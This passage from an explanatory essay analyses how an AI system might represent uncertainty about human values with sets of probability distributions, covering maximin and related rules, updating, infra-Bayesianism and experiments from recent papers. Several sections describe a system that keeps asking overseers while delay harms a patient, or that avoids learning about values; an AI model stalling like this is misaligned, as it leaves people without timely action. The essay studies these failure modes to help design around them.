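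Whether a system loses the 0.2 depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a maximin system adds up the results of both policy changes and predicts its own later choice. If it has adopted the first change, adopting the second guarantees 0.2 overall, whereas rejecting it risks −0.4, so it will adopt the second. If it has rejected the first, it will reject the second too and end with 0. It therefore adopts the first. A system that uses maximality could still lose the 0.2, because it could permissibly reject each change when the time comes. To avoid this, it would need to compare whole plans at the start, where "adopt both" beats "reject both" under every distribution, and then keep to the plan it chose.

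Elga's objection to plans carries less weight for a system that people design. He asks what reason a perfectly rational person has to keep a plan once it no longer serves their desires. Designers only have to ask whether a system that keeps its plans does better than one that doesn't, and they can build it accordingly. The harder problem is that a system seldom knows in advance all the decisions it will face. If it doesn't know that the second policy change is coming, it can't plan for it, and a rule that permits rejecting each change separately won't prevent the loss.

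### Waiting and asking also have costs

Maximin is often described as the cautious rule, and here it recommends what looks like the cautious action. But it does so only because the table gives asking again a value of 5.2. The recommendations change if that number does:

| Value of asking again | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.0 | Act 2 | Act 1 or Act 2 | Act 1 or Act 2 |
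| Between 5.0 and 5.27 | Ask again | All three | Act 1 or Act 2 |
| Between 5.27 and 5.8 | Ask again | All three | All three |
| Above 5.8 | Ask again | Ask again | Ask again |

The estimated value of asking therefore affects what the system does more than the choice between maximin and other decision rules, except when the estimate falls within a narrow band, as it does in the example.

Asking is also unlikely to be worth the same under every value hypothesis. If the patient gets worse during a delay, asking might be worth only 4.2 under welfare. Its expected values at the three corners are then 4.9, 4.8 and 4.9. Act 2 is better at every corner, so all three rules again exclude asking.

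Maximin can lead a system to keep asking questions while the losses from delay add up. Suppose each round of asking lowers the value of every later outcome by 0.1, and the answers never narrow the set. After one round, the acts guarantee 4.7 and 4.9, and the table would put asking at 5.1. Every option has lost the same amount, so maximin still ranks asking first, as it will in every later round. After ten rounds, Act 2 guarantees 4.0, down from 5.0 at the start. The mistake is to value asking as if it led to a good result when it leads only to more asking. A system could avoid this by valuing each question according to what it expects to do with the answer, or its designers could limit the number of rounds.

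Caution by default is safest when waiting does little harm and the alternatives are irreversible, as stopping a treatment may be. When waiting also does irreversible harm, no option is neutral, so "do nothing" should be listed in the table with a utility under each hypothesis. The overseers can also help set these utilities, since how bad a delay would be is partly a question about values.

### Experiments with language models

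Two recent papers measure how hedging against uncertain preferences affects language models. Both use methods that hedge around a central estimate of what people prefer. Neither intersects reports from overseers, so the results are relevant to how a system acts when preferences are uncertain, but not to whether intersection is a good way to represent those preferences.

#### Penalising uncertain scores

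Developers often tune a language model using a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and found that they gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. Their method uses the average score, but penalises the tuned model more for departing from its original behaviour on answers whose scores vary a lot.

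They tested the method on GPT-2 with the ten reward models, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For the latter two, a larger language model gave each answer a range of scores to represent the variety of human opinion. In each of the seven set-ups, they tuned eighty models with the method and eighty without it, and checked how often tuning made the model worse.

For GPT-2, this happened 5% of the time with the method and 29% of the time without it. In the other six set-ups, the method lowered the risk by between 5 percentage points (from 29% to 24%) and 29 percentage points (from 36% to 7%). Average scores with and without the method were statistically indistinguishable in all seven set-ups, but Banerjee and colleagues note that ordinary tuning can in theory do better when the estimated scores happen to be accurate. The benefit shrank when the uncertainty was similar for all answers, because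 there is then little basis for ranking one answer above another.

These results depend on what counted as the truth. For GPT-2 it was the score from a larger reward model, and for the other two it was the middle of the range that the scoring model gave. The second choice guarantees that the central estimate is right, and a system with real overseers can't assume that.

#### Preparing for the worst preferences nearby

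*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to maximin on a set. It represents preferences by the probability, for every pair of answers, that a person would prefer one to the other. The set contains all such preferences within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the estimate. The paper trains a model to do as well as possible against the strongest rival model under the worst preferences in the set, and compares this method with NashMD, which treats the estimate as exact.

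The first experiment used sixty artificial problems with three answers each. The first answer narrowly beat the second, while the second clearly beat the third and the third clearly beat the first. A small error in the estimate could therefore reverse the narrow result. When the preferences could shift by as much as the training had allowed for, the robust method had a better worst case than NashMD on all sixty problems, closing 91% to 97% of the gap to the best achievable result.

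Models trained with a radius of 0.4 did worse than NashMD, on average, when preferences could shift only by 0.05 or 0.10. At 0.05 they did worse on all sixty problems. Critics of maximin would expect this loss from a set that is too wide, and it occurred even though the set was centred on the estimate.

The second experiment most closely resembles a group of overseers. It used 8,000 openings of film reviews, each with eight possible continuations, and three simulated groups of annotators who favoured detailed, concise or balanced writing. The estimate gave the groups equal weight. Ahmed and colleagues then drew 600 other weightings at random and counted how often the robust model's choices were preferable to NashMD's. The lowest figure across 25 combinations of settings was about 77%. But the smallest training radius did best, with 98.6% in the mildest test compared with 93.4% for the largest,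 so extra caution brought no benefit here. Their weightings covered only the part of the convex hull of the three groups' preferences around the equal mixture. A test of the full hull would include weightings that ignore two of the groups.

Finally, they trained a small language model to summarise posts and had three other language models, not used in the training, compare the summaries. The robust version won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49%, a tie, in the sixth. The paper states that none of the experiments verifies its theoretical guarantees.

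In both papers, the set or spread always includes the estimate, so it can't be empty, and the designers choose how wide to make it. An intersection can be empty, and it has no centre unless someone computes one afterwards. The models in these experiments also had to answer every time, so the results give some evidence of how much is lost by hedging, but none of how much is lost by asking again.

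## Can such a system learn more about human values, and would it try to?

Gathering more evidence about what people value, such as by asking another question, is worth the delay only if the evidence can change what the system does next. Whether it can depends on the system's initial credal set and on whether the system plans all its choices in advance or makes a new choice after each answer.

### Updating every distribution

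The usual way to learn with a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it separately. Suppose a survey of former patients gives a result that is twice as likely if autonomy is right as it is if welfare or fairness is right. The system doubles the probability of autonomy in every distribution and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. With the overseers' consistent reports (minimums of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2), this moves the corners of the small triangle as follows:

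| Corner before | Corner after | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.67, 0.20, 0.13) | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.57, 0.21, 0.21) | 6.6 | 4.4 |

One survey has settled a choice that the reports left open, because Act 1 is now better at all three corners than both Act 2 and asking again, which yields 5.2. Checking the corners is enough because Bayes' rule turns straight lines into straight lines.

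A report excludes some distributions and leaves the others unchanged, whereas evidence such as a survey result shifts all of them. A second independent survey with the same result would shift them further. But using evidence this way requires someone to specify how likely the survey result is under each hypothesis, which for human values is itself a matter of judgement.

### Why a vacuous set may never narrow

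Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. Someone with no other information might allow "all green" any probability p from 0 to 1. After they draw one green marble, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = p ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p)

This turns 0.5 into about 0.91 but leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Because the formula is continuous and increasing, the new probabilities still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They would still cover it even if we drew four billion green marbles with replacement.

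Someone can learn if the range of starting probabilities stays some fixed distance from 0 and 1. Excluding only 0 and 1 themselves isn't enough, because the range still includes probabilities as close to 0 as we like. If p starts between 0.01 and 0.99, three green marbles raise the lower end to 0.91. If the lower end starts at one in a million, it takes seven green marbles to raise it to 0.91. Rinard argues that any particular end point looks arbitrary, and here that choice determines how fast someone learns.

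Conclusive evidence is an exception, though evidence about human values is rarely conclusive. For example, drawing a single red marble rules out the hypothesis that all the marbles are green, however wide its range of probabilities was, because a red marble would have probability zero if that hypothesis were true.

The system can have trouble learning about any hypothesis that its set allows to be certain or impossible. With a ≥ 0.4 and no other report, the set includes (1, 0, 0), which gives autonomy a probability of 1. Evidence for autonomy can raise its lower probability from 0.4 towards 1, but fallible evidence against it cannot bring its upper probability below 1. Once the other two overseers have reported their minimums, every distribution in the set gives every hypothesis a positive probability, so evidence can move the whole set in any direction.

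In the running example, the convex hull of the conflicting reports is the vacuous set, so a system that switched to it after a contradiction could collect surveys forever without narrowing the set. This is another argument against falling back on the hull when reports conflict.

### How evidence can widen a set

Evidence can also make a set wider, an effect that statisticians call dilation. Suppose the system has ruled out fairness and gives autonomy and welfare a probability of exactly 0.5 each. It asks a new adviser which is right, but it knows nothing about the quality of this person's judgement. Let r be the probability that the adviser answers correctly, whichever hypothesis is right. If the answer is "autonomy", the probability of autonomy becomes

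0.5r ÷ (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r

and r could be anything from 0 to 1. If the answer is "welfare", the probability of autonomy becomes 1 − r, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. So the system knows before it asks that either answer will turn an exact 0.5 into complete ignorance.

The calculation is correct. The adviser might be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the answer could be strong evidence, but the system can't tell in which direction. If it knew that r was at least 0.6, an answer of "autonomy" would give a range of 0.6 to 1, which is wider than before but much more useful. The system should therefore learn something about an adviser's reliability before relying on the answer.

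### Merging before or after updating

Suppose two overseers report exact probabilities, one (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the other (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), where the last number is the probability given to fairness. No distribution satisfies both reports, so their intersection is empty. If everyone then learns that fairness is wrong, each overseer drops it and rescales the other two probabilities, and both arrive at (0.5, 0.5, 0). They now agree because they had disagreed only about fairness. A system that had intersected the reports before learning this would have an empty set and nothing to update.

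The order of intersecting the reports and ruling out a value can matter even when the reports are compatible. Suppose the first overseer allows the line segment from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the second allows the segment from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The segments meet only at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the system intersects them and then rules out fairness, autonomy has a probability of exactly 0.75. If it rules out fairness first, each overseer's range for autonomy becomes 0.5 to 0.75, and the intersection is that same range.

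Intersecting the reports before updating never gives a wider set than intersecting them afterward, since any distribution in both original reports will, once updated, be in both updated reports. The extra precision is real if the right distribution satisfies both original reports, but it may not be if an overseer was wrong about fairness.

The order makes no difference if the evidence is possible under every hypothesis and the overseers agree on how likely it is under each one. Bayes' rule is then reversible, so updating never turns two different distributions into the same one. Fallible evidence of this kind can therefore change inconsistent reports but can't reconcile them.

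Intersecting the overseers' reports before learning a fact can give a different result from intersecting them afterwards if the fact rules out a hypothesis. Intersection therefore fails Stewart and Ojea Quintana's shared learning requirement, which the convex hull meets. To handle this, the system can keep every overseer's report, not only the intersection, and combine the reports again after it learns something.

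### Infra-Bayesianism

All these updates assume that the right account of human values is on the system's list. Infra-Bayesianism starts from the same problem with hypotheses about the world. A Bayesian agent has good learning guarantees when one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly. But the world is more complex than any model that fits inside an agent, partly because the world contains the agent. Learning theorists call the case where no hypothesis is exactly right the non-realizable case.

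Vanessa Kosoy explained how such a system can learn in an interview on the podcast AXRP, using the example of an endless sequence of bits. An agent may be unable to predict the whole sequence but still suspect that every second bit is 0. It can represent this hypothesis by the set of all distributions that make those bits 0 and leave the others open. The agent gives each hypothesis of this kind a prior probability, finds a plan's worst case under each one, and averages these worst cases using the prior. If the sequence has this pattern, the agent can learn and exploit it without having a full model of the sequence.

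A value hypothesis could be partial in the same way. It might include people's desire to run their own lives without specifying what else they care about. That would be a natural way to handle an incomplete list of values, but the unspecified part would need limits. Otherwise, every act would have a terrible worst case.

#### The update rule

Updating each distribution separately fits badly with choosing by the worst case. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, show this with a fair coin. (Diffractor is the name under which Alex Appel posts.) The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

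- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side the coin shows is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees only 0.25. Before the toss, the agent should therefore plan to say "tails" whichever side the coin shows.

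Now the coin shows heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so updating each one separately leaves both unchanged. Each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

The infra-Bayesian solution is to remember what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. Instead of a plain distribution μ, each member of the set has a scale λ and a constant b, and it values a payoff f at λE_μ(f) + b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update on an observation L as

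(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μL is the part of μ in which the observation occurs, and g is the return function, which scores whole histories of actions and observations. The added term is the expected return from the histories that the observation ruled out. This return depends on what the agent would have done in those histories. A rescaling step follows.

After heads, COPY keeps a weight of 0.5 and gains a constant of 0.5, because the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. REVERSE HEADS also keeps a weight of 0.5, but its constant is 0.25. Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The guarantees are the same as before the toss, so the agent still says "tails". When every hypothesis is a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

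#### Intersections and empty sets

Kosoy describes intersection and the convex hull as the "and" and "or" of a kind of logic. Unlike in classical logic, "and" doesn't always distribute over "or". For example, the convex hull of the exact probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 contains 0.7, so "0.7 and (0.6 or 0.8)" leaves 0.7. But "(0.7 and 0.6) or (0.7 and 0.8)" leaves nothing, since both intersections are empty. A system that mixes the two operations therefore has to fix their order, because the order can change the result.

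An empty set represents a contradiction, something ruled out under a hypothesis. Its lower expectation is infinite because it contains no distribution that could make the minimum finite. Kosoy uses this for problems in which a predictor has foreseen what the agent will do. The agent's model assigns the empty set to every case where the prediction is wrong. Since an infinite payoff is never the worst case, the agent plans as if the predictor were right.

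That convention would be dangerous if applied to overseers' reports. An action that made the overseers contradict each other would leave an empty intersection, and so would appear infinitely good. Infra-Bayesianism gives the empty set a clear meaning, but designers would still need one of the repairs for inconsistent reports.

### Is worst-case reasoning suited to learning values?

Infra-Bayesian agents usually know their utility function but are uncertain about the world. Roger Dearnaley asked whether the theory also applies to an agent that has to learn what people value. He suggested treating the unknown utility function as part of the environment, so that the agent would make the most pessimistic assumptions about it that the evidence allowed.

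Dearnaley then asked whether such an agent would try to learn more. Discussions of the theory call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". Dearnaley wondered whether, if Murphy always ensures the worst, learning about values might lower the best possible outcome without ever raising the guaranteed one. In that case, the agent would consider research on values pointless.

One person tentatively replied that the theory is useful for showing how much is possible when the truth lies outside an agent's hypotheses, but leaves plenty of room for a better guide to practice. They also warned that the utility numbers in a good infra-Bayesian agent might make no sense to people, which would be an obstacle if people are supposed to check what the agent has learnt. Dearnaley objected that a successful learner's utilities should match ours except for their scale and starting point. The answer was that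 the utilities needed to produce a good policy depend on how the agent makes decisions.

In the running example, suppose people think the system should carry out Act 2, given the consistent reports. A maximin system asks again instead, because asking has a guaranteed value of 5.2 and Act 2 has only 5.0. A designer could make the system choose Act 2 by setting the value of asking at 4.9, but that number would misrepresent what people value, because nobody thinks asking is that bad.

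### How much learning is worth

Whether learning is pointless can be tested on the same example. Suppose the system could find out for certain which value hypothesis is right before it acts. It would choose Act 1 under autonomy and Act 2 under welfare, for 10 units each. Under fairness, the best it could do is hold off, which is worth 5.2. The expected value of learning first is therefore

10a + 10w + 5.2f = 10 − 4.8f

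In the consistent set, f is at most 0.3, so the lower expectation is 10 − 1.44 = 8.56. Without learning, maximin guarantees 5.2.

| What the system knows | Guaranteed without learning | Guaranteed with learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reports | 5.2 | 8.56 | 3.36 |
| Autonomy at least 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.12 | 1.92 |
| Welfare at least 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.64 | 1.44 |
| Nothing (the vacuous set) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |

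A worst-case reasoner can have a strong reason to learn. With the three reports, it would give up as much as 3.36 units for the answer, only slightly less than the roughly 3.51 that a system using only the midpoint of the triangle would give up. The worst case is the least favorable distribution in the set, and no distribution in this set gives fairness a probability above 0.3. Even in the worst case, then, there is at least a 70% chance that the answer is "autonomy" or "welfare", and either answer lets the system do much better than holding off.

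With the vacuous set, Dearnaley's worry is justified. In the worst case, fairness is certainly right, and learning this would only lead the system to hold off, which it would have done anyway. The system would therefore refuse to learn more about human values if learning had any drawback, even though it is the system that knows the least about them.

The value of learning depends on the utilities as well as the set. If another act were worth 7 under fairness and nothing under the other two hypotheses, learning would raise the guarantee from 5.2 to 7, even with the vacuous set. With that set, learning is worthless only when the best result under at least one hypothesis is no better than what the system can already guarantee.

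Real answers can be wrong. Suppose a survey gives the right hypothesis with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. On the consistent set, choosing Act 1 after "autonomy", Act 2 after "welfare" and holding off after "fairness" guarantees 7.56, still far above 5.2. The system would do better to ignore the survey on the vacuous set, where the same plan guarantees only 5.06 because wrong answers sometimes lead it to act when fairness is right.

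### What changes if the system plans again after each answer

These figures assume that the system follows the plan it made before it heard the answer. With the survey, it would choose the same option if it instead updated the consistent set on any of the three answers and applied maximin again.

Before the adviser of unknown reliability speaks, autonomy and welfare each have a probability of 0.5, so Act 2 has an expected value of exactly 6. After either answer, the probability of autonomy can be anything from 0 to 1. Act 2 then guarantees only 2 and Act 1 guarantees 0, so a maximin system that chooses again after the answer holds off and gets 5.2. The system can foresee this before it asks, and it would give up as much as 0.8 units to avoid hearing the adviser.

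A system that plans in advance has no such reason to avoid information, because it can plan to ignore the answer. Here that plan is "Act 2, whatever the adviser says", which guarantees 6.

The infra-Bayesian update produces the same behaviour without a separate commitment. Suppose the adviser says "autonomy", and the plan after "welfare" was Act 2. The branch that did not occur contributes 0.5(1 − r) × 2 + 0.5r × 10 = 1 + 4r. The three options are then worth:

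Act 2: (1 + 4r) + (5 − 4r) = 6

Act 1: (1 + 4r) + 5r = 1 + 9r

Holding off: (1 + 4r) + 2.6 = 3.6 + 4r

The lowest values, all possible at r = 0, are 6, 1 and 3.6, so the system still chooses Act 2. If r is low, the adviser's answer makes Act 2 better here, but the opposite answer would have made it worse, and the update includes both effects.

As Kosoy notes, the right update therefore depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. This is demanding for a system still learning about values, because it would have to remember what it had planned to do if it had received different answers.

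### What is proved about learning credal sets

So far the likelihoods were given, but a system might instead have to learn from experience which credal set applies. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study this in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In a robust bandit, the true hypothesis gives each arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward.

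Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The actual learner's regret over T rounds is

R = T × V* − the expected total reward

The learner's performance is compared with a guarantee rather than with the best choice in hindsight. So the learner has to find out what the adversary is allowed to do, but doesn't have to predict which of those things it will do.

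The main result concerns a linear special case. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome, with a technical condition on how those constraints meet the ball. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and keeps regret over T rounds to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on that rate. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth of what it was.

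In a simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of about T^(2/3), the learner starts with a small estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm. For a block of rounds, it plays the arm whose worst estimated outcome is best. If the average outcome falls outside the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate to include it. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block's length. The faster algorithm ends a block early if the outcomes are surprising enough.

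Unlike sets formed by intersecting reports, which shrink as reports are added, the learner's sets here start too small and grow as the adversary reveals what it can do. Starting too small makes the learner optimistic. It never discovers options the adversary doesn't use, but it doesn't need to know about them.

The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as letting the outcomes fill a simplex (the general form of a triangle) instead of a ball. The distributions over three value hypotheses also form a triangle, so the efficient method may not carry over to sets like the ones in the running example.

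The result also does not involve uncertain values, because the learner knows the reward function from the start and is uncertain only about how outcomes depend on its choices. The framework does cover a learner that sees a numerical reward after each choice without knowing in advance how choices lead to rewards. That number could be a person's rating, but learning how to get high ratings is not the same as learning what people value.

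### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems in which choices don't change the state of the world. As a check, they gave it a single distribution and ran it on four two-armed bandits, where it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

They then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of the classical agents, whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the allowed region. But the paper acknowledges that a classical agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second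 arm. The set again fails to narrow, here by design, because it allows an adversary to change the chances at any time. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore never switched, even if the first arm kept giving more reward.

In the experiment where the agent did learn, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. Some worlds were safe. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for that too. These are the results for agents that always picked the arm with the highest estimated value:

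| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using a hypothesis drawn at random according to its probability, barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. With this method, the agent had a catastrophe rate of 64.5% and a median regret of 595.2.

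The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, but about a hundred times worse when most were safe. Its regret in the mostly safe case was 39.6, the same as the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The agent learnt which arm gave more reward, then avoided that arm because it might be trapped.

The comparison with the wrong prior is less impressive than it looks. The reported regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while the better arm gains only 0.4 per pull in a safe world. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid it once the probability of a risky world exceeded 0.04. A modestly cautious prior would therefore have prevented the disaster in the third row, which requires a prior as extreme as 1%.

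These experiments don't involve uncertain values either. Every agent's goal is to get high rewards, and it observes each reward as it arrives, so it is uncertain only about the environment. To test value learning, an experimenter would have to hide the rewards and let the agent decide whether an overseer's answer is worth what it must give up to get it.

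## Is a set better than a single distribution for uncertainty about human values?

A system with one distribution over the value hypotheses would never face an empty intersection and could always rank its options. Whether it should use a single distribution depends partly on how much its evidence supports and partly on whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance, vagueness in the values, or disagreement between people.

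### What a single distribution has to invent

Elga argues against sets, but he gives a good example of why they appeal to people. A stranger on the street pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 18% as the probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, and more computation wouldn't settle it.

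Evidence about human values is often like this. A system could fall back on equal probabilities, but these depend on how somebody has divided up the list of hypotheses. In the running example, probabilities of one third each put Act 2 ahead of Act 1, at about 5.7 to 4.7. Suppose somebody splits autonomy into two hypotheses, freedom from interference and having real options, and both score the acts as autonomy did. Each of the four hypotheses now gets 1/4, so autonomy gets 1/2, and Act 1 is worth 6 while Act 2 is worth only 4.75. The system would stop the treatment instead of continuing it, although nobody has learnt anything about patients. A report that autonomy has a probability of at least 0.4 still holds after the split, as a minimum for the two versions together.

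A system with a single distribution also has to fill in whatever overseers leave out. If the only report is a ≥ 0.4, the ranking of the two acts depends on how the system divides the remaining probability, which the overseer didn't mention. A system with a set can leave the division open.

Finally, a single distribution can't represent the difference between a tie and a lack of ranking. If two acts have the same expected value, improving Act 1 by 0.01 makes it the better choice. Under the three consistent reports, Act 1 is between 0.8 units better than Act 2 and 1 unit worse. Improving it by 0.5 changes this to between 1.3 better and 0.5 worse, so the acts remain unranked. Similarly, people who are torn between two options often stay torn when one of them is made slightly better.

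### Do impossibility theorems call for sets?

Another argument for uncertain objectives comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should not have an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. No such ranking respects all of our strong moral intuitions. One of the theorems he uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions:

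- Quality: there is a population whose members all have the same very high welfare that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
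- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

Suppose everyone in the excellent population from the quality condition has a welfare of 100. Now we raise them all to 101 and add a crowd of people at 1. Dominance addition implies that the result is no worse. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion implies that putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that. Egalitarian dominance implies that putting everyone at 3 is better than putting everyone at 2. But 3 is a very low welfare, so the quality condition implies that the original population is at least as good as the one with everyone at 3. Together, these comparisons imply that the original population is better than itself, which is a contradiction.

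Eckersley argues that learning values from people wouldn't avoid the problem, since their choices between pairs of outcomes would contain the same circle. One of the two ways he proposes to make the objective uncertain is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that a partial order must leave at least two comparisons in such a circle open, because if it left only one open, the others would settle it.

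His other proposal is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. With n conditions in the circle, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. Here n is 4, so that minimum is 1/4.

None of this requires a credal set. Eckersley doesn't use them, and his second proposal is a single distribution. One argument for sets is that a system that averages utilities over its hypotheses and ranks outcomes by the result has a complete ranking again, so the theorem applies to that ranking. But Eckersley's suggested rules avoid such averaging. Under one of them, the system takes the action most likely to be best only if it beats the runner-up by some margin of probability, and otherwise asks for supervision. A credal set can also avoid the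 problem if the system ranks one outcome above another only when every distribution agrees. But so can a partial order with no probabilities in it, so the theorems support leaving some outcomes unranked but don't show that imprecise probabilities are the reason to do so.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and it seems doubtful, because even if a system can't decide between autonomy, welfare and fairness, money and control might be useful for all three.

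### A distribution over distributions

Elga argues that sets give bad guidance over a series of bets, and concludes that probabilities should be exact. But he also says that the same evidence may permit several distributions, as long as each is exact. A designer who accepts his argument still has to choose one of them, and in the running example that choice can determine whether the patient's treatment continues.

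Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, proposes a hierarchical model as a more constructive alternative. You might give a football team a 50% chance of winning because you know the two teams are evenly matched, or because you know nothing about either. Lassiter argues that the 50% only summarizes your beliefs about the teams' skill and consistency, which are much more spread out when you don't know the teams. The hierarchical model represents these beliefs with a single distribution over the quantities that determine the chance of winning.

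The same structure helps with learning. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, your probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5, but the standard deviation of your estimate of the bias has fallen from about 0.29 to 0.03. Like the set in the urn example, a set of all the priors in a standard family would hardly narrow, because updating each prior separately doesn't penalise those that predicted the tosses very badly. If you put weights on the priors, updating shifts weight away from those priors.

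An AI system would most naturally use such a hierarchy for the reliability of its overseers. The adviser from the previous section, for example, is right with an unknown probability r. If every r is equally likely, a probability of 0.5 for autonomy stays at exactly 0.5 after the adviser's first answer, whereas the set of all possible reliabilities spread it from 0 to 1. If the adviser then gets nine of ten test questions right, the expected value of r is 10/12, and an answer of "autonomy" raises the probability of autonomy to about 0.83. As before, though, questions about values rarely have known answers to test the adviser against.

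A set can also learn here if its members don't give too much weight to the prior relative to new evidence. Suppose it contains only priors that carry as much weight as two earlier answers, in any proportion of right to wrong. The probability that the adviser's next answer is right then starts anywhere from 0 to 1, but after nine right answers out of ten it is between 9/12 and 11/12. Lassiter discusses a method of Peter Walley's, which also has one adjustable number, and objects that such methods work by bringing in assumptions that the defenders of sets wanted to avoid. That's true, but the set only requires an assumption about how fast to learn, while a single distribution also requires one about where to start.

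Lassiter accepts that a single prior is partly arbitrary, but argues that learning is impossible without some assumptions and that evolution has presumably given people priors that work well enough. An AI system's prior over human values has no such evolutionary history. Someone chooses it, and people with different values have reason to care who does. Lassiter also limits his conclusion to the beliefs of individuals and says it doesn't count against using sets to represent the beliefs of groups. What a system gets from several overseers is closer to the beliefs of a group.

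Minimax weighted expected regret is a compromise between a set and a distribution over distributions. The system keeps a set but gives each distribution in it a weight, which starts at 1 and falls if other distributions predict the evidence better. An action's regret under a distribution is how far its expected value falls below that of the best action under the same distribution. The system multiplies each regret by the distribution's weight and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

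Let the system start with the vacuous set and receive survey results that are each twice as likely if autonomy is right. The distribution that is certain of welfare, under which Act 1 has a regret of 10, drops to a weight of 1/2 and then 1/4:

| Survey results | Largest weighted regret of Act 1 | Of Act 2 | Of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 4.8 |
| One | 5 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Two | 2.5 | 8 | 4.8 |

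After two results the system carries out Act 1, although the set hasn't narrowed. So a system can learn from complete ignorance without choosing a single prior. It still has to start with equal weights and judge actions by their regret, which can change when somebody adds an option.

### Are the boundaries of a set just as arbitrary?

If 0.43 is too exact a probability for autonomy, a range of 0.4 to 0.5 might seem worse, since it contains two exact numbers and there may be no clear reason to choose them over 0.38 and 0.52.

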